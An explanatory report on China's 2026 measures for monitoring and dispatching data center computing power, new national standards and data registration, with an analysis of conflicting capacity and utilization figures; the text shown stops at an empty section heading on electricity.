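# China's 2026 measures on data center monitoring, national technical standards and data registration

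## What was announced, by whom and when

Between July and September 2026, several Chinese government agencies issued measures and progress reports relevant to artificial intelligence. The National Data Administration (NDA), the central agency for data policy, gave figures for a national system that tracks the computing capacity of data centers. The agency also wants to use the system to send work to them. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved 338 national technical standards, including a safety standard for automated driving and one for AI medical devices. Official data registration also grew, through a public listing of government-held data and a new, voluntary procedure for companies to record their rights in data.

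These measures are separate. They were announced on different days, and none of the announcements refers to the others. They are easy to mistake for one program, partly because the dates are close together and partly because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) guides a second monitoring platform, whose announcement in September resembled the NDA's in August.

### The agencies

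The NDA, created in 2023, sits under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *National Data Administration*, it coordinates the building of data infrastructure and the sharing and use of data, and regulates the digital economy. MIIT oversees industry and telecommunications. It licenses the companies that sell data center services and writes the five-year plan for their sector. SAMR regulates markets, including product quality and monopolies, and has the authority to approve national standards. The Standardization Administration plans, numbers and publishes those standards. It has been part of SAMR since 2018 but keeps its own name, and Chinese reports usually print the two names together.

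The boundary between the NDA and MIIT is less clear than these job descriptions suggest, since both work on computing infrastructure. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划*, a 2025 action plan to link the country's computing resources, cites two documents from 2023 as its basis. One came from the NDRC and concerns "East Data, West Computing", a program that began in 2022 to shift data centers toward western provinces with cheap and plentiful electricity. MIIT and other ministries issued the other, which concerns the quality of computing infrastructure. Each side now has its own monitoring platform.

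### Data as a factor of production

The NDA's work on registration follows from China's decision to treat data as a factor of production, a basic input to the economy like land, labor or capital. USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), an issue brief from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, traces that decision. The Communist Party's Central Committee named data a factor at a plenum in 2019, and in April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council (the cabinet) listed it as a fifth factor beside land, labor, capital and technology. Officials had recognized that analyzing data raises productivity, but much of the data was held by the ministries and companies that had collected it, in incompatible formats. Treating data as a factor means that it should move, at a price, to whoever can use it, as land and capital do. A land market needs titles and a registry, and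 since 2020 China has been building the equivalents for data, including registration. It issued a framework on property rights, trading and the division of revenue (the "Data Twenty Articles") in 2022 and created the NDA in 2023. Accounting rules in force since January 2024 allow companies to record data as an asset on their balance sheets.

AI has since become another reason for the policy. USCC argues that the leading AI developers have largely used up the open web as training material, so the scarce data is now held by firms and institutions. MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026) reported that NDA officials likewise presented their August plans as a way to supply AI and other new industries with government data. USCC, whose mandate is to look for security risks, also argues that Beijing opened a market in data only after three laws of 2016 and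 2021 had secured state control over private holdings, and that the pooling that helps buyers also makes the data easier for the state to use. The dates only partly support the claim about timing, because the 2020 decision came before two of the three laws, although the framework that opened the market came after all of them.

### Computing power and its units

"Computing power" in Chinese policy means the calculating capacity of the machines in data centers, and officials treat it as infrastructure, like water or electricity. Some definitions also include the capacity to store data and move it through networks, as in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a Global Times article that China's trade promotion council republished. "Intelligent computing power" is the part that AI chips provide, as opposed to general-purpose processors or scientific supercomputers.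 The headline figures of 2026 are all for intelligent computing power.

Officials state computing power in two units. One PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. The NDA usually publishes in PFLOPS and MIIT in EFLOPS. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gave 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, which is 2.185 million PFLOPS. Chinese texts also count in ten thousands, so "245万 PFLOPS" is 2.45 million PFLOPS.

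The NDA labels its totals "FP16", meaning that each number in the calculation takes up 16 bits. AI chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific supercomputing, so these totals are not comparable with the usual supercomputer rankings. They also measure capacity, which is what the chips could do at full speed, whether or not anyone is using them.

On this count, China had 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, the second-largest total in the world, according to the NDA's annual review, as reported in *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布* (高, 2026). The total reached 1.88 million by the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English channel. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, gave the end-of-June total and said it had grown 177 percent over the year, according to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (央视新闻, 2026). The NDA put the total at 2.45 million at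 the end of July.

The last two figures may not be comparable. If the NDA and MIIT counted the same machines in the same way, China added 265,000 PFLOPS in July alone, compared with about 305,000 in the whole of the previous quarter. That is possible given the year's growth, but a difference in how the two agencies count could also explain the jump. The press reports don't explain either agency's method.

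### The order of events

- March 2025: the NDA opened its national platform for public data registration on a trial basis. Public data here means data that government bodies and public service providers hold.
- July 2026: the NDA issued trial guidelines for data property registration, the voluntary procedure in which an approved body examines and records who holds which rights in a set of data.
- 4 August 2026: the authorities announced the mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems.
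- 10 August 2026: SAMR made known that it had recently approved 338 national standards, of which 15 are mandatory and 323 recommended, meaning voluntary unless something else makes them binding. The business news outlet Yicai carried the announcement, in 第一财经's *市场监管总局批准发布一批重要国家标准* (2026). The automated driving standard belongs to this batch, along with standards for marine air conditioners and lift doors.
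- 25 August 2026: at a press conference, NDA officials counted more than 300,000 data resources, products and services in the public data register. All 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland were by then registering data, as 郭 (2026), in *国家数据局：规范开展公共数据授权运营*, reported.
- 29 August 2026: an NDA official told a big data trade fair that the national monitoring and dispatch platform covered 1.45 million PFLOPS at the end of July. 高 and 向 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, carried the figure for the state news agency Xinhua.
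- 11–13 September 2026: at an industry conference in Langfang, near Beijing, MIIT announced that monitoring of computing power now extended across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The statement concerned MIIT's own China Computing Power Platform.
- Mid-September 2026: the NDA's national system for data property registration was running on trial, with data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as the approved bodies, as 科技日报's *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (2026) described.

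### What was new in August 2026

Of the three measures, only the national technical standards were a new formal act around 10 August, and that is the date of a news report on approvals SAMR had already given. The August news on data registration consisted of figures and a plan to expand it. The new rules, which cover data property, came out in July.

No known founding act for the NDA's monitoring system dates from August 2026. The reports of 28 and 29 August give the latest figures for a system already in operation and mention no decree, launch date or new obligation for data centers.

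There is good evidence that the platform had been operating for months. At a conference in Fuzhou in late April, the NDA said that 1.37 million PFLOPS of computing capacity was on the platform, which CGTN gave as about 72 percent of the national total. In June, a reporter for People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) visited the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, where staff displayed real-time data on the country's computing resources. According to CCPIT, the NDA's review of 2025, published the same month, described a trial platform that was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities. It could also dispatch work to 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity, meaning it could send computing jobs to data centers with room for them. In mid-July, 新华网's *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) again put the platform's coverage at about 70 percent.

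The closest thing to a launch came on 28 August, when more than 20 dispatch operators, which route computing jobs to data centers, formally joined the NDA's platform, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed network with more than 250,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work), joined that day at the NDA's invitation. 钛媒体's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026) reported that its tasks include building and running a dispatch platform, connecting it to the monitoring system and helping to write technical standards. Adding these operators was a real step, because a system used only for monitoring would not need them. But the platform still had "test and verification" in its name, and in June People's Daily had described the full platform as something the NDA had yet to deploy.

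The August figure is less of an advance than it looks, because the platform's share of national capacity fell from roughly 73 percent at the end of March to 59 percent at the end of July. Monitored capacity rose by 80,000 PFLOPS over that period, to 1.45 million, while the national total rose by 570,000. The August reports don't include the percentage. Perhaps the newest data centers had not connected yet, though nothing in those reports confirms it.

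MIIT's September announcement has a similar history. Ten provincial-level regions, including Shanghai, Jiangsu and Qinghai, had connected their local platforms to the national one by 23 August 2025, according to Zhu (2025) in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. The other 21 joined over the following year, which 林 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, described as a rollout after an early pilot. MIIT's "nationwide" therefore refers to the number of provinces connected. 周 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, quoted the chief engineer of MIIT's research academy as saying that all 31 had joined, but gave no share of capacity to compare with the NDA's. A week later, Xinhua still described the platform as "steadily connecting" the provincial ones.

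Projects in this field are often described as "first" or "national". In June 2023, the same academy and the operator China Telecom presented a platform for scheduling computing power, with links to the clouds of Huawei and Alibaba. JW Insights' *CAICT and China Telecom unveil the country's first national computing power scheduling* called it the country's first national platform of this kind.

The policy calendar probably influenced the 2026 timing. MIIT's action plan had set a 2026 deadline for national, regional and industry platforms, and a 2028 deadline for standardized links between public computing resources across most of the country. 2026 is also the first year of the 15th Five-Year Plan, and in April the Party's Politburo had listed the computing network among six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics.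 Both agencies therefore had reason to show progress by the autumn. The only new restriction on data centers that summer came separately in June, when, according to USCC, three agencies including the NDA reportedly curbed the building of small data centers and required new projects to locate in central hubs.

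## How the national monitoring of data centers works

In Chinese computing policy, monitoring means collecting readings from data centers: how much capacity they have, what state it is in and, in some systems, how much customers are using. A data center that only takes part in monitoring sends readings but receives no jobs, customers or instructions. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research academy, gave a similar definition in September. According to 周, He Baohong described a system that can determine total national capacity, detect its current state and track how it runs.

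### Monitoring, dispatch, sales and inspection

Dispatch uses those readings to assign computing jobs to data centers. A customer submits a job with its requirements, such as the type of chip and the time available. A dispatch operator compares these with the free capacity in different data centers and the speed of the networks between them, then picks a data center and sends the program and data there. The data center runs the job and returns the result. Dispatch requires some monitoring, because the operator has to know which data centers have free capacity, but a government could monitor every data center in the country without being able to send a job to any of them. Most of the figures that Chinese agencies publish are for monitoring rather than dispatch.

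Officials often compare the planned network to an electricity grid. In People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), on the network's construction, Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center likened data centers to power stations and communications networks to transmission lines. The comparison conveys the basic idea, but computing power is less interchangeable than electricity. A program written for Nvidia's chips may need changes before it runs on Huawei's, so a dispatch operator has fewer places to send a job than the total free capacity suggests. The article also describes an animation studio in the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong that sends rendering work to a cluster of data centers in Gui'an, far inland. The article attributes this to the computing network but doesn't identify who dispatched the job, and the studio could have arranged the same thing through an ordinary contract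 with a cloud company.

A third activity is selling computing services on marketplaces that Chinese officials call "computing supermarkets", where providers list services and customers rent them. The customer chooses the provider, whereas in dispatch the operator's software can choose. Whoever runs a marketplace needs to know what its sellers offer, but not how busy their chips are.

Licensing and inspection are regulation in a stricter sense than monitoring. A license allows a company to operate, and in an inspection, officials check a facility against a legal limit and can act on the result. 中国电子报 (2026), the ministry's newspaper, reported that MIIT's energy-saving inspections for 2026 cover computing facilities as well as steel, cement and aluminum plants. Local authorities should in principle inspect all companies in these industries by the end of 2027. In Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026),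 the city's commission for the economy and information technology, ordered checks of whether computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (server cabinets) meet mandatory limits on energy use. Neither of the national monitoring platforms has a known limit of this kind, so a data center can report idle machines or old chips without breaking a rule.

### The NDA's platform

The full name of the NDA's system translates roughly as the "monitoring and dispatch test and verification platform" of the national integrated computing network. The NDA's department for digital technology and infrastructure manages at least part of the recruitment. According to 钛媒体, the department issued the invitation to the National Supercomputing Internet.

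Data centers and dispatch operators both connect to the national network. Data centers supply readings, and the NDA counts the centers by facility and by capacity. Dispatch operators bring their own customers and links to data centers. For example, Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, runs a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips in Zhengzhou, at a core node of the National Supercomputing Internet. A Sugon executive told People's Daily that the cluster sells computing services and has also joined the national network's dispatch system, which is meant to give different types of machine in different regions a common point of access.

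Data centers are also monitored locally. Staff at the Horinger cluster of data centers in Inner Mongolia use their own platform to monitor and dispatch capacity from several clouds. Shanghai has a municipal "monitoring and dispatch platform", which the city's data bureau traces to the 2023 NDRC document on East Data, West Computing. Platforms like these probably pass readings to the NDA, but the public accounts don't describe how, and some data centers may report to the NDA directly.

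The design was still in progress in spring 2026. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), a draft technical specification for monitoring platforms, cites a construction guide for the national monitoring and dispatch platform, which it also lists as a draft. The specification has little authority because an association of e-commerce companies in Guangxi is responsible for it. It also contains text obviously left over from another document, including an English title about clinical examinations. Still, its reference list, dated April 2026, is some evidence that the NDA's platform was operating before the construction guide was finished.

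The NDA has larger plans for dispatch. Its head, Liu Liehong, told the April conference in Fuzhou that computing services were moving from supplying resources to delivering tasks (CGTN, 2026). The platform would then have to do much more than count capacity, because customers would order a result, such as a trained model or a rendered film, and let the network choose the machines.

### MIIT's platform

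The China Computing Power Platform grew out of provincial platforms, which connect to a national one. According to Zhu, central and local governments, state-owned enterprises and private investors founded it jointly. It is therefore partly a commercial venture. MIIT "guides" it, and CAICT publishes its figures and speaks for it at conferences. The platform is both a monitoring system for officials and a computing supermarket for customers.

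When the first 10 provincial-level regions connected in August 2025, the goal was to connect 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. The first group left out Guangdong, one of the largest users of computing, as well as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, which have some of the largest data center clusters. In January 2026 MIIT brought the deadline forward to the end of 2026. Its notice on automated monitoring, which CCTV's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026) summarized, applied that deadline to all 31 regions and the "key computing companies". Regions and companies were to join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform, with procedures for checking the quality of the data.

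The word "automated" in that notice marks a change from older methods. Under those, a company or a provincial office fills in a return every month or quarter, and the figures are out of date by the time they reach the ministry. In an automated system, software in the data center or on the provincial platform sends the readings instead. 林 listed slow monitoring and uncertain totals among the problems the platform was supposed to solve.

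By September 2026 all 31 regions had connected, more than three months before the deadline. That met only part of the January goal. The announcement in Langfang included a count of provincial platforms but no number for the key computing companies, whose own data centers hold much of the capacity that matters for AI. The companies may report through the provinces, or their batch may be unfinished.

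The supermarket side has grown too. By CAICT's count, it had more than 1,000 registered business users and over 100 service providers in July 2025. 林 put the September 2026 figures at more than 10,000 users and 200 providers, with about 2,000 computing products and over 300 AI models on offer. These figures cover customers and listings, so they don't show how much capacity the platform monitors. The "several billion" monitoring records it has accumulated don't show this either. A thousand data centers that each sent ten readings a minute would produce over five billion records in a year, whether they held a small or a large part of the country's chips.

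Officials said the platform had entered a stage of monitoring, coordination and dispatch across the whole network, but the same account lists putting unified dispatch into practice as one of the next steps. On MIIT's side, monitoring and sales therefore exist today, but national dispatch is largely a plan.

MIIT is also building a separate system of "interconnection nodes", which will collect its own data. The ministry's telecom bureau explained in *《算力互联互通行动计划》解读* (2025) that interconnection means linking computing resources with different owners and chip designs in a standard way, so that users can find and use them. According to 李 (2026), a notice of 6 February organized the system into one national node, which already existed, and regional and industry nodes. By September MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes.

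The ministry's plan for the nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), gives each computing resource an identifier, somewhat like an internet address. A gateway that handles these identifiers provides real-time information about the resource, the platform that offers it, the dispatch of jobs and the applications in use. The stated purpose of this monitoring is operational security. It could provide more detail than a count of capacity because it tracks jobs as well as machines, but it covers only resources that have joined the system. The 2025 action plan limits interconnection to "public computing power", which appears to mean capacity open to outside customers. It is unclear how the nodes' data relate to those of the China Computing Power Platform.

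### What data centers report

As far as is known, neither agency has published a list of the quantities its national platform collects. The best available evidence is *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), an interface specification that Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, issued in November 2025 for its own dispatch platform. It specifies for programmers at each data center exactly what data to send.

Under the specification, a data center sends data every day over an encrypted connection. It lists its servers and storage, and every AI chip individually with its brand, model and rated speed. It reports how much capacity it has sold and how much is left. It also names each customer, with the customer's official registration number and industry, and divides the capacity each customer rents into domestic and Nvidia chips. Each day's data includes hourly records of how heavily each customer used the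 processors, memory, storage and network. A separate part of the interface covers contracts, including files and a code for the intended application.

Xiamen's specification covers far more data than a government would need to count capacity. The city wrote it for a platform that is supposed to match customers with data centers, so Xiamen may not pass all of the data to Beijing, and other cities may collect less. The specification does show that detailed automatic reporting is practical and that at least one local government has asked for it.

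The Guangxi draft is a second, weaker indication of what engineers expect from such platforms. It calls for readings of the most important quantities, such as the load on AI chips, at least once a minute, and of the others every five minutes. To get them, a platform can install a small program on the data center's machines, which gives finer detail, or use existing interfaces and network traffic, which doesn't disturb the work on the machines. The draft recommends the second method for equipment that belongs to third parties. It also calls for data on electricity use and on the type, priority and duration of jobs.

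At the national level, capacity is the only quantity that both agencies clearly have. The NDA must also know roughly where that capacity is, because it publishes the share located in the eight national computing hubs, the regions that East Data, West Computing designated for large data centers. It is less clear whether the agencies have data on electricity use. The NDA's review of 2025 gave an average power usage effectiveness of 1.34 for very large facilities, according to CCPIT. That ratio is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so someone measured both, but the figure could have come from company returns or energy inspections. None of the nine categories in Xiamen's daily report covers electricity.

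The national announcements omit utilization, the share of capacity in use. Both agencies have real-time data of some kind, but neither has published a national utilization rate from its platform. They may collect utilization data without publishing it, or receive it from too few data centers to calculate a meaningful average.

Whether a data center has to join depends on the channel. MIIT's January notice is an instruction to provincial authorities and key companies. Because MIIT licenses the industry, a large company would probably find it hard to refuse, but the published summary doesn't define a key company or mention a penalty. Joining the NDA's platform looks more voluntary, at least for dispatch operators, since the best-known one joined by invitation.

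Shanghai's arrangements are the clearest. In a 2026 call for "computing ecosystem partners", the city's data bureau and its telecom regulator asked suppliers of computing power to apply by 15 June. Applicants had to promise to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and amount of their capacity, and provide stable service, normally for at least a year. Applying was optional, so a company that builds a cluster only for its own use would have little reason to do it.

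### The standards behind the readings

Readings from different data centers can only be added together if everyone measures in the same way, and methods can easily differ. Xiamen's specification, for example, defines the "usage rate" in its summary figures as the share of capacity that a data center has rented out, whether or not customers are using it. Suppose that one data center with 100 PFLOPS rents out 90, and its customers keep those chips busy 30 percent of the time. Another of the same size rents out 50, and its customers keep them busy 80 percent of the time. Their usage rates are 90 and 50 percent, but customers use an average of 27 PFLOPS at the first and 40 at the second. Xiamen can detect this difference because it also collects hourly readings for each customer, but a national platform that received only the summary would not be able to.

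Capacity has a similar problem because the specification doesn't fix the numerical precision. It calls for each chip's rated speed, and for the highest value where the manufacturer gives a range. Many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so identical machines would appear to differ by a factor of about two if one data center entered the 8-bit rating and another the 16-bit rating. The NDA labels its national totals FP16, so it has at least chosen a common basis at that level.

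TC609, the national technical committee for data standards, is responsible for writing common rules. It was formed in October 2024. The NDA oversees it, and a state institute for electronics standards provides its secretariat. On 7 June 2025 the committee published seven draft documents on the computing network. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, records a public consultation on them that ran until 6 July. Trivium China's *New technical standards assess AI data center efficiency* (2025) incorrectly described them as released standards.

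The seven drafts covered these subjects, according to Digital Policy Alert:

- how a data center connects to the network, which the committee calls "grid integration", as for a power station
- how to manage resources and dispatch jobs
- how to measure use for billing
- how to measure efficiency
- how to run services and match buyers with sellers
- the interfaces for monitoring
- how to assess the capability of a computing center

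The document on monitoring interfaces affects the readings most, because an interface standard specifies which quantities a data center sends and in what units and format. The efficiency document could define "utilization". The billing and dispatch rules matter only when jobs move between data centers.

By November 2025 the committee had formally issued nine documents on the computing network, according to a set of slides (TC609, 2025). The seven drafts are probably among them. At least one of the seven has an official number, since the Guangxi draft cites the technical requirements on managing and dispatching resources as TC609-6-2025-05.

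TC609 calls all of them "technical documents" rather than national standards. It uses this form when an industry needs rules urgently or a subject is still too new for a standard. The documents are meant to build agreement first, and the committee has listed the computing network as a priority for full national standards. A data center therefore has to follow a technical document only if something else requires it, such as a contract or the conditions for joining a platform. Under the Shanghai call, for example, a supplier that has promised to connect "as required" must use whatever interface the city specifies.

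There is also no sign that MIIT's platform uses TC609's documents. Lin said the ministry's monitoring system has uniform specifications but did not name them, and the ministry's chief engineer said in September that work on a guide to computing standards would speed up. If the two agencies adopt different interfaces, a data center that reports to both will need two sets of software, and the agencies' totals may never match exactly.

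### How much capacity the NDA's platform covers

Of the two agencies, only the NDA publishes coverage as an amount of capacity. The figures appear in several announcements, and their wording varies.

| Date | National total (PFLOPS) | On the NDA's platform | Share of total | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 million | 1,129 facilities | Not given | "monitoring" (CCPIT) |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 million | 1.37 million PFLOPS | 73% | "connected" (CGTN) |
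| End of July 2026 | 2.45 million | 1.45 million PFLOPS | 59% | within monitoring scope (高 and 向) |
| 12 September 2026 | Not given | Not given | "Over 60%" | under unified monitoring (People's Daily) |

The platform would have needed nearly 1.79 million PFLOPS by the end of July to keep its March share. That is 335,000 PFLOPS more than it had, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

The March and July figures may use different definitions. "Connected", the term used in March, suggests a working technical link, while "within monitoring scope", the term used in July, could include data centers that the NDA has listed but not yet linked. If so, the July count is broader and the real drop in coverage was larger than the figures show. But if the March figure included data centers that had a link but sent no regular readings, the change of definition could explain some or all of the drop.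 The March wording comes from an English report, so the difference may also be just a translator's choice.

The NDA may also have changed what its total includes. If it began to count machines that it used to leave out, coverage would fall even if the platform had not changed. One test is to divide the monitored capacity at the end of July by MIIT's lower total for the end of June, 2.185 million, which gives 66 percent. That overstates coverage because the total is a month older, yet it is still well below the March figure. Coverage therefore very probably fell, by between 7 and 14 percentage points if the monitored figures are comparable.

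The choice of total may also explain the September figure of "over 60 percent". The platform would have needed 1.47 million PFLOPS, only 20,000 more than it had in July, to reach 60 percent of the NDA's July total. It had already reached 60 percent of MIIT's June total. Xinhua's mid-July figure of about 70 percent fits neither total and probably dated from the spring.

Small data centers far from the main hubs can't account for all the capacity that the platform doesn't monitor, according to the NDA's own figures. More than 85 percent of national capacity, or at least 2.08 million PFLOPS, was in the eight hubs and three zones for joint planning of computing and electricity at the end of July. Even if every monitored chip was in one of those places, at least 630,000 PFLOPS there, roughly 30 percent of their capacity, was outside the platform. Besides new clusters that had not yet connected,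 this unmonitored capacity may include clusters that companies use only for themselves.

The end-of-2025 figures include the only published number for dispatch. The English text calls the system a "trial and verification platform" and doesn't name the agency that runs it, but it is almost certainly the NDA. The figures come from the NDA's annual review, and the system's name matches the one 第一财经 gave for the NDA's system in August. MIIT's platform has a different name and had connected only part of the country at the time.

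The review counted 110,000 PFLOPS as available for dispatch, about 7 percent of the national total and a small fraction of what the platform was monitoring three months later. The operators that joined in August may have raised the available capacity considerably, but the NDA has not updated the figure. The number of jobs actually dispatched is unknown.

### How the two platforms fit together

MIIT's "nationwide" and the NDA's 59 percent can both be true, because MIIT is counting provinces. A province counts as connected once its platform is linked to the national one, even if only a few of its data centers report to that platform.

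MIIT's national total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 is not evidence that automated monitoring reaches every data center, because MIIT had such totals before the platform could have supplied them. According to Zhu, it gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, nearly two months before the first 10 regions connected. The 2026 figure is 177 percent higher, which matches the growth MIIT announced, so the two figures belong to one series. The ministry evidently has another source, most likely returns from companies and provincial offices, and may still be using it. The network of provincial platforms can fairly be called nationwide, but it remains unproven that monitoring covers data centers nationwide.

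The platforms overlap. Both agencies want to track the same machines, and MIIT's next steps include a "nationwide" mechanism for coordinated dispatch of work, which the NDA's platform is also supposed to provide. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地* (2026) reports that the State Council called in September for stronger monitoring and dispatch of computing resources, but it doesn't indicate which agency should lead.

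No public evidence suggests that the agencies share a national database. They publish separate totals in different units, which they would have little reason to do if they shared one, and MIIT gives a count of provinces without the share of capacity that a shared database would easily provide. The agencies may exchange data informally, but the only documented cooperation is local, as in Shanghai. The city's data bureau and telecom regulator recruited suppliers at the same time for a municipal monitoring and dispatch platform, which follows the NDRC's program, and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta, which follows MIIT's. Their notice refers to both as "the platform", and suppliers make a single set of commitments covering both. Data centers in cities that combine the paperwork this way may be able to report once for both agencies, while those elsewhere may have to report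 twice or to only one agency.

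## Why the government wants to see idle capacity and electricity use

Chinese officials have two reasons to monitor data centers. Many centers do far less work than their owners planned, even though AI companies can't get enough good computing power. Data centers also use more electricity every year, which power companies have to deliver to wherever the centers are. Both problems are tied to the program that shaped where China builds data centers.

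### East Data, West Computing

The NDRC announced the East Data, West Computing program in 2021 and launched it fully in February 2022. Most demand for computing comes from eastern cities, far from the west's cheap electricity. The program concentrates new data centers in eight hubs and connects them with fast fiber-optic lines. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) divides the hubs into two groups. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing serve large regional economies. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have the energy and space, and the plan calls for them to make better use of what they build.

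The hubs contain ten designated clusters of data centers, such as Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia. Officials now call the layout "8+10+3", where the 3 refers to zones in which computing and electricity are planned together. Western data centers are meant to take work that can wait, mainly training AI models and processing data in batches. Data centers near the eastern cities handle inference, or running a trained model to answer users' requests.

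Idle data centers were one reason for the program as well as a result of it. In June 2022, Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a body under the NDRC, told China Securities Journal (2022) that the program was partly intended to reduce vacancy in central and western data centers. Wang also proposed that eastern and western cities share the tax revenue and GDP credit from data centers, since an eastern city otherwise gains little by sending computing work west.

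Inner Mongolia best shows the appeal of putting data centers where electricity is cheap. According to Xinhua, green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year, and a signal reaches Beijing within 5 milliseconds. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up operations there.

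### The building boom

Places with weaker advantages also built data centers. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for a July 2025 report, republished by Malay Mail (2025), and found that state investment in computing data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investment in 2025 had already reached 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang, which isn't one of the eight hubs. Project cancellations also rose, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months before the report.

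Local governments had reasons to build ahead of demand. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on China's roughly 500 AI data centers, argues that higher authorities judge local officials on investment, server racks and computing capacity in PFLOPS, while companies care about hours of chip time sold and the cost of each answer from a model. One county in Shandong planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors had counted on governments and state-owned firms to be the customers. Guo, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, says in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026) that many local governments still work like property developers, who put up a building and then wait for tenants.

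### Where the 20–30 percent figure came from

The best-known figure for idle capacity comes from the same Reuters report, in which four unnamed sources estimated utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. The report doesn't specify which data centers or what period the estimate covers, or how the sources defined utilization. Some of the sources may have seen official data, since the NDRC was then conducting a nationwide assessment, but the report doesn't confirm this.

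BTW Media soon repeated the estimate without its qualifications, stating as fact that China had licensed over 7,000 data centers, "many running at just 20–30% utilisation". Reuters had not applied the estimate to those 7,000 centers. That number was a separate figure from an engineer at CAICT for all the computing centers that MIIT had licensed.

Other figures measured different things. The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) cited a State Information Center report that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of the capacity of their processors, which were ordinary processors, not AI chips. In 2026 a JPMorgan report repeated an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objected that the estimate combined web hosting, cloud services, supercomputers and AI clusters.

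### What utilization measures

A data center's utilization rate depends on which capacity and which kind of use it measures. For example, a data center might have room for 1,000 AI chips but only 700 installed, so its racks are 70 percent full. Customers use the chips 12 hours a day, or 50 percent of the time, but the chips run at only 60 percent of their rated speed during those hours because they wait for data or run poorly adapted software. The installed chips therefore deliver 30 percent of their rated output (0.5 × 0.6), which is 21 percent of the rated output of 1,000 chips (0.7 × 0.3). People in the industry call all of these percentages utilization. Guancha lists five versions, including the share of capacity that brings in revenue.

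Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reported a newer figure, which MIIT gave at a press conference in July. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) collected three others.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | MIIT, end of June 2026 | Rack space with equipment in it |
| 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 | Hours of AI chip time used, out of hours supplied |
| About 30% | Inspur, a server maker | Average use of AI data centers, method not given |
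| Under 30% | Tencent Cloud, 2026 | Load on the chips multiplied by their efficiency |

These figures are consistent with one another, since a center can fill its racks and still have few customers. CAICT's is the most useful because it gives both the card-hours used, 1.4 billion, and the card-hours supplied, 3.8 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, presented the result in November as the utilization rate for the whole country.

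That is probably too broad. Supplying 3.8 billion card-hours takes about 434,000 cards running all year. Dividing the national capacity in mid-2025, 788,000 PFLOPS, by that number of cards gives 1.8 PFLOPS per card, more than most AI chips in China can deliver at 16-bit precision. The CAICT figure therefore seems to leave out a large share of the country's chips. If it leaves out the clusters that big technology companies run for themselves, real utilization is higher, because those clusters are busy. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in the company's cloud were idle.

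Zhang Jin, who manages Tencent Cloud's solutions business, multiplied an average load of 0.5 by an average efficiency of 0.6, which gives effective use of 30 percent. By these numbers, 50 percent of capacity is idle. Another 20 percent is lost while the chips are working, and sending them more jobs would not recover it. Huxiu therefore overstated the idle share when it concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power goes to idle machines.

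Utilization varies widely between owners. CAICT's report on AI computing infrastructure (2025) singled out centers built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to do better. Guo puts utilization at 60 to 85 percent for the best centers with around a thousand chips, and at 25 to 45 percent for most state-owned and western centers of that size. Utilization also depends on the brand of chip. According to Guo, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centers with lesser-known brands stand idle.

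### Electricity and PUE

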